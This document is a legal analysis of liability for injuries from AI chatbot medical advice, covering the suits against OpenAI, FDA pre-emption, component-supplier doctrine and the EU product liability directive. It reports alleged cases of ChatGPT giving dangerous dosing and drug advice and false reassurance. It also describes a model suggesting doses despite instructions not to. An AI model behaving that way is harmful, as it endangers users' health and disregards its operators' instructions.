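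OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says it has improved its safeguards. Under California law, Winters could use precautions taken after the injury as evidence for a strict liability claim, but not to prove negligence.

### Negligence per se

Winters also claims negligence per se, under which a company that breached a safety statute is presumed careless unless it proves that it acted with reasonable care. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code sets four conditions for this presumption. Winters relies on section 2052, which bans practising medicine without a licence, and separately on section 4999.9, which bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is giving the advice.

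| What section 669 requires | Section 2052 | Section 4999.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The company violated the statute | Uncertain | No, because the statute was not yet in force |
| The violation caused the injury | Disputed | No |
| The statute aims to prevent this kind of harm | Yes | Probably |
| The statute protects people like the user | Yes | Probably |

The claim under section 4999.9 should fail because the section became operative on 1 January 2026, more than five months after Winters's embolism. California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and Winters's lawyers cite no evidence that it did. The same objection applies to Nelson's death in May 2025.

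Even if the dates were right, the statute's wording would be a problem. It covers a "term, letter, or phrase", and Winters's lawyers quote none that presents ChatGPT as a licensed human. They argue instead that ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history implied the expertise of a licensed professional.

Newer suits may avoid the timing problem. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. She died in 2026, so the statute could apply to any conversations she had that year. Her parents would still have to find wording in those conversations that implied the advice came from a licensed human. David Rosenthal, whose suit is covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed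 medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, was in hospital in 2025 and faces the same obstacle as Winters.

The claim would therefore have to rest on section 2052 alone. That section was in force throughout, and it exists to protect patients from unqualified treatment. But a court would first have to accept that a company practises medicine when its software diagnoses someone, and no court has settled that question.

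Winters also has a problem because the section forbids treating the sick "in this state", and he lives in Florida and last worked as a pastor in North Carolina. His lawyers can argue that OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT in California, but states usually regulate medical practice according to where the patient is. Nelson was a student in California, so his parents do not have this problem. They will instead have to explain why advice about recreational drugs counts as treatment. Recommending Xanax for nausea is arguably treatment, but giving tips on getting high is not.

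Causation is also difficult to prove. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not evidence of negligence, because lacking a licence does not in itself injure anyone. The patient had to prove that the treatment was unskilful. New York later changed this rule by statute, and the decision never bound California courts, but a judge there could find its reasoning persuasive.

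California also lets unlicensed people offer some kinds of care if they disclose in writing that they are unlicensed and avoid certain acts, such as telling someone to stop a prescribed drug. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI does not qualify for this exception, but their complaint undercuts their argument by stating that OpenAI "did not" commit the disqualifying acts. Their stronger argument is that OpenAI never made the required disclosure.

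Section 2052 could support the presumption by itself if a court accepted all of this, and Nelson's parents have a better chance of persuading one than Winters does. Even then, a plaintiff would have to prove that bad advice caused the injury, and OpenAI could try to show that it had been careful. A plaintiff who can prove careless advice hardly needs the statute, so ordinary negligence is the safer basis for both suits.

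### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. Under this law, courts can order a company to return money or change its conduct, but they cannot award damages for an injury.

Winters's lawyers allege all three kinds of practice. They say OpenAI practised medicine unlawfully, unfairly put engagement before safety, and misled users about ChatGPT's reliability. For the loss, they rely mainly on the personal data he gave OpenAI. His paid subscription, which began in June 2025, seems a more conventional basis, but the complaint mentions it only in a footnote. If he wins on this claim, the refund will be tiny. The claim matters mainly because it lets a court order changes to OpenAI's products.

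Winters also claims that ChatGPT invaded his privacy by intruding on his freedom of thought. This is the complaint's most novel claim and probably the least likely to succeed, because he chose to have the conversations.

### OpenAI's likely defences

**Protected speech.** Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech. Even a ruling that ChatGPT's answers are speech would not necessarily defeat a medical claim, because patients can sue for malpractice over a doctor's advice, which also consists of words.

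Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for information that comes from "another information content provider", such as a user who posts on a forum. It does not fit these suits well, because OpenAI's own model wrote the advice and the law counts anyone who helps create information, even "in part", as one of its providers. OpenAI would have to argue that the model only rearranged what other people had written, which is hard when the answer discusses one man's symptoms.

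Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still dispute causation or blame someone else. The law governs what a defendant may argue in court, and both suits began after it took effect, though OpenAI might object that the injuries happened before then.

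A company can argue that the user's own choices caused the harm. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company said that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI could make a similar argument about Nelson, who chose to take illicit drugs. His parents can answer that his drug use was foreseeable, since ChatGPT had recorded his drug problem in its memory.

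In California, a user's share of the blame reduces the damages but does not end the claim. If a jury found Nelson 40% to blame and set the losses at $2 million, his parents would receive $1.2 million. In Florida, however, someone more than half to blame recovers nothing in most negligence cases, and in North Carolina almost any fault by the injured person defeats the claim. OpenAI therefore has reason to argue that another state's law governs Winters's case.

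An injured user must prove that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI disputed this in the Raine case, saying that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The court had not decided the issue when Mondaq reviewed the case.

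Winters's medical evidence supports two accounts of how ChatGPT could have harmed him. His doctors thought that sitting still had caused the large clots, but also that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If the small clots came first, ChatGPT's advice to rest did not start the illness, but its reassurance may have delayed the diagnosis by weeks. OpenAI can argue that the two accounts conflict, and point out that the emergency crew did not send him to hospital either. Winters does not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, so either account could be enough if medical experts support it.

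The central issue in Nelson's case is whether he would have taken Xanax without the chatbot's advice. OpenAI can point out that he raised the idea himself, while his parents can point to the dose the chatbot suggested and its failure to address his later symptoms.

### What the later rulings decided

Judges have ruled several times in suits against OpenAI since *Garcia*, but the two rulings below barely address liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes an order that grouped twelve suits about psychological harm. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge refused to wait for a similar case in state court.

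| Case | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, May 2025 | Claims about the app's design and warnings could proceed | Whether the chatbot's words were speech, and whether it caused the death |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, February 2026 | One court would coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI | Every question about liability |
| Federal suit over a murder-suicide, April 2026 | The suit could run alongside a state case | Whether OpenAI was responsible |
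| *Doe v. OpenAI*, April 2026 | OpenAI had to keep one user's account locked for about three weeks | Whether OpenAI was responsible |

### What a court would need before halting ChatGPT Health

The plaintiffs in both suits ask for an order pausing ChatGPT Health until independent experts find it safe, but Nelson and Winters used GPT-4o in the general chatbot. OpenAI announced the health product months after both injuries.

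To get a temporary order before trial, the plaintiffs would have to show that they were likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than pausing the product. To get a permanent order, they would have to win a claim that allows one and show that the harm is likely to continue. Either order would require evidence about the current product. Winters's lawyers call ChatGPT Health "a product built on ChatGPT-4o's foundational architecture", but by July 2026 it was running on newer models.

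An injured user's best evidence is the triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of about half of the emergencies. A judge would probably want to see the test repeated on the current models and hear testimony about whether OpenAI has fixed the failures.

Pausing ChatGPT Health might also do little good. People with access to it still had most of their health conversations outside it, and many would return to the general chatbot, the kind of product that Nelson and Winters used. An order requiring ChatGPT to send people with specific danger signs to emergency care would address the alleged failure more directly. It would also be easier to enforce than an order that depends on unnamed auditors and an undefined safety standard, which a judge might prefer to leave to the FDA.

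The emergency order in *Doe v. OpenAI* was narrow. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a woman asked a San Francisco court to protect her from a former partner who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed little burden on it. An order halting a service nationwide would require much stronger evidence.

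### How FDA authorisation could change a claim

Federal law sometimes overrides state law, an effect called pre-emption. For medical devices, a federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats a state-law injury claim as such a requirement, so FDA authorisation can protect a company from being sued. The extent of that protection depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device.

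| Status of the tool | Likely effect on a user's claim |
|---|---|
| Not a device, or covered by enforcement discretion | The claim survives, because the FDA has set no specific requirements for the tool |
| 510(k) clearance | The claim usually survives |
| De Novo authorisation, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Uncertain; it may depend on the specific conditions the FDA set |
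| Premarket approval, the strictest review | Federal law bars most claims about design and warnings |

In deciding whether patients can sue over a medical device, the Supreme Court has distinguished mainly between 510(k) clearance and premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let a patient sue the device maker Medtronic over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA mainly checks whether such devices are equivalent to older ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred claims over a heart catheter with premarket approval, because the FDA had examined that device's safety in detail.

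A patient can still sue over an approved device if the company broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty. For example, a company that switched to a new base model without the required FDA permission might lose its protection from lawsuits over injuries the new model caused.

OpenAI cannot argue that FDA authorisation blocks an injury claim over ChatGPT Health, because the product has none. UpDoc's diabetes software has 510(k) clearance, but that clearance would probably not block an injury claim. A user generally can't sue just because a company skipped FDA review, since Congress left enforcement of device law to the federal government. The user needs a separate claim under state law, such as negligence.

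### An injury from the blood-pressure add-on

Version B dismissed a blood pressure reading of 190 over 125, and the user then had a stroke. Suppose the user lives in California and had also reported blurred vision. Negligence would be the most straightforward claim, because the add-on is meant to interpret readings and gave false reassurance about an obvious danger sign.

The user would need a doctor to testify that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the stroke. If treatment prevents only 40% of such strokes, the claim for the stroke would fail however bad the advice was, because California does not compensate people for losing a less than 50% chance of a better outcome.

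Version B is also more likely than Version A to count as a product, because it takes a measurement and returns an assessment, much as an instrument does. Version A repeats general information, like the mushroom encyclopedia. Version C is the most exposed under section 2052 because it chooses a dose for a particular patient. 510(k) clearance would probably not protect its maker from a suit.

The company's own records could decide the case. A test report showing that Version B handled 300 emergencies correctly would be good evidence of care, though not a complete defence. If the report instead showed that Version B repeatedly gave false reassurance, and the company launched it anyway, the user could seek punitive damages. California allows these when clear and convincing evidence shows that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

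## How liability is shared among the companies

In the pending suits over ChatGPT's medical advice, OpenAI trained the model, ran the platform and offered the tool, so the suits don't test how a court would divide responsibility between companies. When a different company fills each of these roles, the injured user needs to know whom to sue, and the companies need to know which of them finally bears the loss. A user may collect the whole sum from a company that caused little of the harm, and that company then has to try to recover money from the others.

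### When the supplier of a component is liable

US courts developed the component-parts doctrine for physical parts such as valves and tyres. The supplier of a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US injury law that many courts follow, the supplier is liable in two situations:

- The part itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
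- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

For example, a company that sells a sound chain is normally not liable if a playground firm hangs a badly designed swing from it. The company is liable if it sold a chain with a cracked link and that link breaks. Even if the chain is sound, the company may be liable if its engineers helped design the swing and the way they attached the chain caused a fall.

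In the *Garcia* case over Character.AI, the mother also sued Google as a component supplier. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let that claim proceed, mainly because of Google's alleged part in integrating its technology into the app. Judge Conway wrote that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character.AI used technology similar to a model Google had made public. But the complaint also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips in Google's cloud. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case, in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

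Conway also let the mother's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing go forward. Such a claim requires that the defendant actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped it, so a company that sells the same routine service to everyone is unlikely to be liable.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concludes from the ruling that the "entire AI supply chain could be pulled into the courtroom". The ruling doesn't go that far. Conway had to assume that the allegations were true, and Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close, since Character.AI's founders had worked on Google's own chatbot model. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury considered Google's role. Goldman criticizes the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI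 Can Proceed*, writing that the novelty of the technology "flummoxes the judge".

The doctrine fits the platform less well, because the platform distributes the finished add-on. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for another seller's laptop battery because Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. A user could argue that a chatbot platform is even more involved, because it runs the add-on. The platform could reply that it sells access to a service and takes no payment for the add-on.

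### Whether a base model is a sound component

The developer's best argument is that a base model is a general tool, like a computer chip. The builder chose to use it for dosing, and a part isn't defective just because someone uses it for an unsuitable job. The argument is stronger if the developer's terms prohibit medical advice and its advertising doesn't mention health.

A user could answer that a model, unlike a chip, produces the text that injures someone. If a model suggests doses despite a clear instruction not to, it arguably has a defect before any builder adapts it. GPT-4 similarly failed to follow its instructions in the test by Weissman and colleagues. The developer also keeps changing the model after supplying it, which a chain maker can't do with a chain.

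The model developer's liability depends largely on whether a court judges the model by the standard for general conversation or for medical use. A model that gets one drug question in 100 wrong might be acceptable for general conversation but unsafe for dosing. A developer that promotes its model's performance on health questions, as OpenAI does, can hardly claim that it didn't foresee medical use.

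Experts could look for the cause of a wrong dose by sending the same question to the same version of the model with and without the builder's instructions. If the error appears both times, the model is the likelier source. If it appears only with the instructions, the add-on's design is the likelier source. If the model and the add-on cause the error only in combination, the developer's liability may depend on how closely it worked with the builder. Publishing general technical documents probably isn't substantial participation, but helping to write dosing instructions could be, which unfortunately gives a cautious developer a reason to help less.

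### Joint liability, comparative fault and indemnity

If several companies are liable, state law determines how much the user can collect from each. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the main rules with a $100,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $100,000 from any one company, even if it was only 1% at fault. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the user bears the share of a company that has gone bankrupt.

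California combines the two. In a negligence case, companies are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost pay, but each owes only its share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a user has $60,000 in bills and $40,000 in pain and suffering, and the builder is 20% at fault. The user can collect $68,000 from the builder, which is the full $60,000 plus 20% of the $40,000. This limit doesn't apply to companies that are strictly liable for supplying the same defective product. A California appeals court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997) that each of them owes the full amount.

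Comparative fault also reduces the total by the user's own share of the blame. Juries may set that share higher because an AI system can't be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors, and 36% put some blame on the AI itself in at least one scenario. When told that an AI system can't legally bear fault, participants moved some of its blame to the victim or the person using the AI in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Much of this was rescaling to make the shares add up to 100%, but in 27% of the answers the shift was larger than rescaling required. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%, which would cost the victim $15,000 of a $100,000 claim.

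Online participants who read short scenarios without deliberating are a rough guide to real juries. The scenarios also treated the AI's supplier as a single company. Nguyen and colleagues expect a developer and a deployer to divide liability by contract, which is realistic for two large corporations but less so for a small builder that has to accept standard terms.

Those terms often include an indemnity clause, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. OpenAI's 2025 business terms required customers to cover third-party claims about the applications they built. Such a clause doesn't stop a user from suing OpenAI, but it may let OpenAI recover its losses from the builder. California courts generally don't apply an indemnity clause to the protected company's own active negligence unless the clause clearly covers it.

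Supplier terms commonly cap what the supplier owes the builder, often at a year's fees. A builder that pays $200 a month might recover only $2,400 from the supplier, even if the base model caused the whole loss. Any indemnity the builder gives is worth no more than the builder's assets and insurance.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law gives injured users a clearer route to compensation. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

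The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product even when people use it over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with the resulting lost income. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

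The directive also does not treat information as a product, which could make it harder for chatbot users to claim compensation. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company could compare a wrong answer to that column. But the directive treats AI systems as software and holds manufacturers responsible for harmful behaviour they didn't expect. That reasoning fits Version C better than Version A, which mostly repeats a leaflet.

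The builder is the manufacturer of the add-on, and the base-model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the add-on's design. If both are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either, and no contract can limit that right. The companies then settle their shares under national law.

MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* likewise says that a company's responsibility depends on its place in the value chain. A developer that bans medical uses can still be liable, because component liability depends on whether the builder controlled the integration, not on whether the developer agreed to it. If the builder uses a free open-source model that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity, the builder is liable for the model's defects and the developer isn't.

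A platform that merely hosts the add-on is less exposed to liability. It can be liable like a distributor if an ordinary consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, provides the add-on. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the user's request. If the builder is outside the EU, the user can also claim against its authorised representative, which foreign makers of medical devices must appoint.

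A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it does both of the following:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

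Turning a general chatbot into a dosing tool could meet this test. A software update could too, and the updated product would then count as newly placed on the market. An add-on launched in November 2026 could therefore come under the new directive after a major change of base model. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, notes that the directive contains little about systems that keep learning after release, so courts will have to work out some of the details.

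### Evidence and presumptions in the EU

The user still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the user shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or a log of model versions. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

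It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the company launched Version C without the certificate that EU device law requires, the user would have a strong argument for this presumption.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The user then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

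The disclosure duty covers only evidence that a defendant has. A builder can't hand over the base-model developer's training records, so a user who suspects a fault in the base model should normally sue both companies.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI liability directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Progress has to be checked country by country, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has reported. The date matters because a person can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the user may have a claim against the state.

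The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on what Mozilla (2025) calls "fragmented liability rules" across 27 countries. The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want a new law, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. For a defective add-on, the product liability directive already does much of what the Socialists and Greens want. It falls further short for a company that was careless but didn't make the defective part, such as a platform that ignored complaints.

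### Clinicians who recommend the add-on

A doctor who recommends the add-on isn't normally liable just because it later gives bad advice. In the United States, the patient would have to show that a reasonably careful doctor wouldn't have recommended it, or would have given clearer instructions. California courts generally treat medical care as a service, so strict product liability wouldn't apply.

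The doctor's legal risk depends on what they said about the tool. Mentioning Version A as a way to read about amlodipine is much like handing out a leaflet. Telling a patient with kidney disease to follow Version C's doses comes close to letting the add-on prescribe. The doctor should check whether the tool suits the patient, explain which advice needs approval and arrange a follow-up. A doctor who keeps recommending the tool after hearing about wrong doses would be hard to defend.

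A clinic can be liable for its employees' carelessness and for its own, such as choosing the tool without looking at any test results. In the EU, a clinic that puts its own name on the add-on may be treated as its manufacturer under the product liability directive, even if another company wrote all of it. Otherwise, claims against the clinic depend mostly on national negligence and contract law.

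The add-on's builder might try to shift responsibility to the doctor. US courts often let the makers of prescription drugs and devices warn the doctor instead of the patient. That rule doesn't suit an add-on that anyone can open without a prescription. In the EU, a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient.

### Proposals for dividing liability

Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes adapting the component-parts doctrine to AI. Courts would consider each company's expertise, its part in the harm, the uses it should have foreseen, the context in which the system was used and the stage where a safety measure would be most efficient. These factors suit a chatbot better than asking only whether the base model was sound. The main objection is that they can conflict. For example, a builder may know more about blood-pressure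 medicines while the developer can correct the error at lower cost, and neither could then predict the result of a lawsuit.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, under which the company that controls the part that failed is liable. A builder would not have to pay for failures in a model it can't change. But some errors appear only when the model and the instructions interact, and an injured patient would have trouble finding out which part failed.

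An economic approach puts liability on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several companies can each reduce it, any company that faces no liability will invest too little in safety. This is a good reason not to exempt platforms from liability. But a court would have to estimate the cost of precautions that nobody took, using figures the companies control.

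Others would make it easier for the user to prove a case. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants negligence law to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. A dangerous answer could then itself be evidence of carelessness. But when three companies are involved, the answer doesn't show which of them was careless.

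*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests treating AI companies like polluters under the US Superfund law, with each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Under that law, though, courts often hold a polluter liable for the whole clean-up unless it shows that the damage is divisible, a rule that would protect users even better. The paper also supports pooled compensation funds. The US vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund could pay patients quickly, but careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless each company's contribution reflected its safety record.

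The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that treats the most advanced AI models as products and has separate rules for a "substantial alteration" by someone else. The draft has the same weakness as the EU's rules, because it is hard to say whether a few lines of medical instructions substantially alter a model.

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The strongest objection is that a large company with a small share of the fault could have to pay for every bankrupt partner, so it might stop hosting small builders. That is a real drawback, but under several liability the patient, who had the least control over the tool, would bear that loss instead.

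### A wrong dose that costs 100,000

Suppose Version C tells a user with low blood pressure to double a dose. The user faints, breaks a hip and loses 100,000, in dollars or euros, in medical bills and wages. The add-on could have gone wrong in three ways:

- **The builder's instructions:** The builder uploaded a dosing table with an error in it, and the base model followed the table correctly.
- **The base model:** The developer updated the model without notice, and the new version confused high readings with low ones. The builder had skipped its own nightly tests.
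- **The platform:** An ambiguous instruction from the builder occasionally produced a wrong dose. Several users reported this to the platform, which did nothing for three weeks.

The table assumes that the user did nothing wrong, every company can pay and no contract shifts the loss. For the US case, it also assumes that a California court treats the add-on and the model as products but doesn't treat the platform as a seller. For the EU case, it assumes that the directive applies, the member state has transposed it and the court treats the wrong dose as a software failure. The percentages are invented. For the update, the developer's share is 80% and the builder's is 20%. For the ignored complaints, the platform's share is 70% and the builder's is 30%.

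| What went wrong | Whom the US user can collect from | Who finally pays in the US | Whom the EU user can collect from | Who finally pays in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder's dosing table | Builder | Builder, $100,000 | Builder | Builder, €100,000 |
| The unannounced model update | Builder or developer, for the full amount | Developer, $80,000; builder, $20,000 | Builder or developer, for the full amount | Developer, €80,000; builder, €20,000 |
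| The ignored complaints | Builder or platform, for the full amount | Platform, $70,000; builder, $30,000 | Builder; also the platform if national negligence law allows | Platform, €70,000, and builder, €30,000, if national law lets the builder recover; otherwise builder, €100,000 |

The builder owes the user the full amount in every row because it supplied the defective add-on. In the EU, it can't avoid liability by arguing that the model changed after launch. The directive holds a manufacturer liable for later software updates within its control, including another company's updates that it has agreed to accept. A builder that relies on a platform's automatic updates has probably agreed to them, even if nobody announced this one.

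The platform's liability in the US is less certain than the table suggests. The user would have to prove that the platform had a duty to act on the complaints. The platform could also invoke Section 230, arguing that the builder created the harmful answer, although a model running on the platform's own service generated it.

An indemnity clause could reverse the result for the model update. If it clearly covered the developer's own mistakes, the builder would have to reimburse the developer for its $80,000 and so bear the whole loss. In the EU, such a clause might also shift the loss between the companies, but it couldn't reduce the user's €100,000.

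If the builder is bankrupt and uninsured, the user in the faulty dosing table case gets nothing under either system, except in an EU country with a compensation scheme. In the model update case, the developer pays the full 100,000 and can't recover the builder's 20,000 share, but in a US state that uses only several liability, the user would get only $80,000. In the ignored complaints case, the California user can still collect everything from the platform, while the EU user must win a negligence claim under national law.

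A small company should therefore get insurance before it offers Version C. It should read the exclusions before buying a policy, because many policies for software companies don't cover bodily injury.
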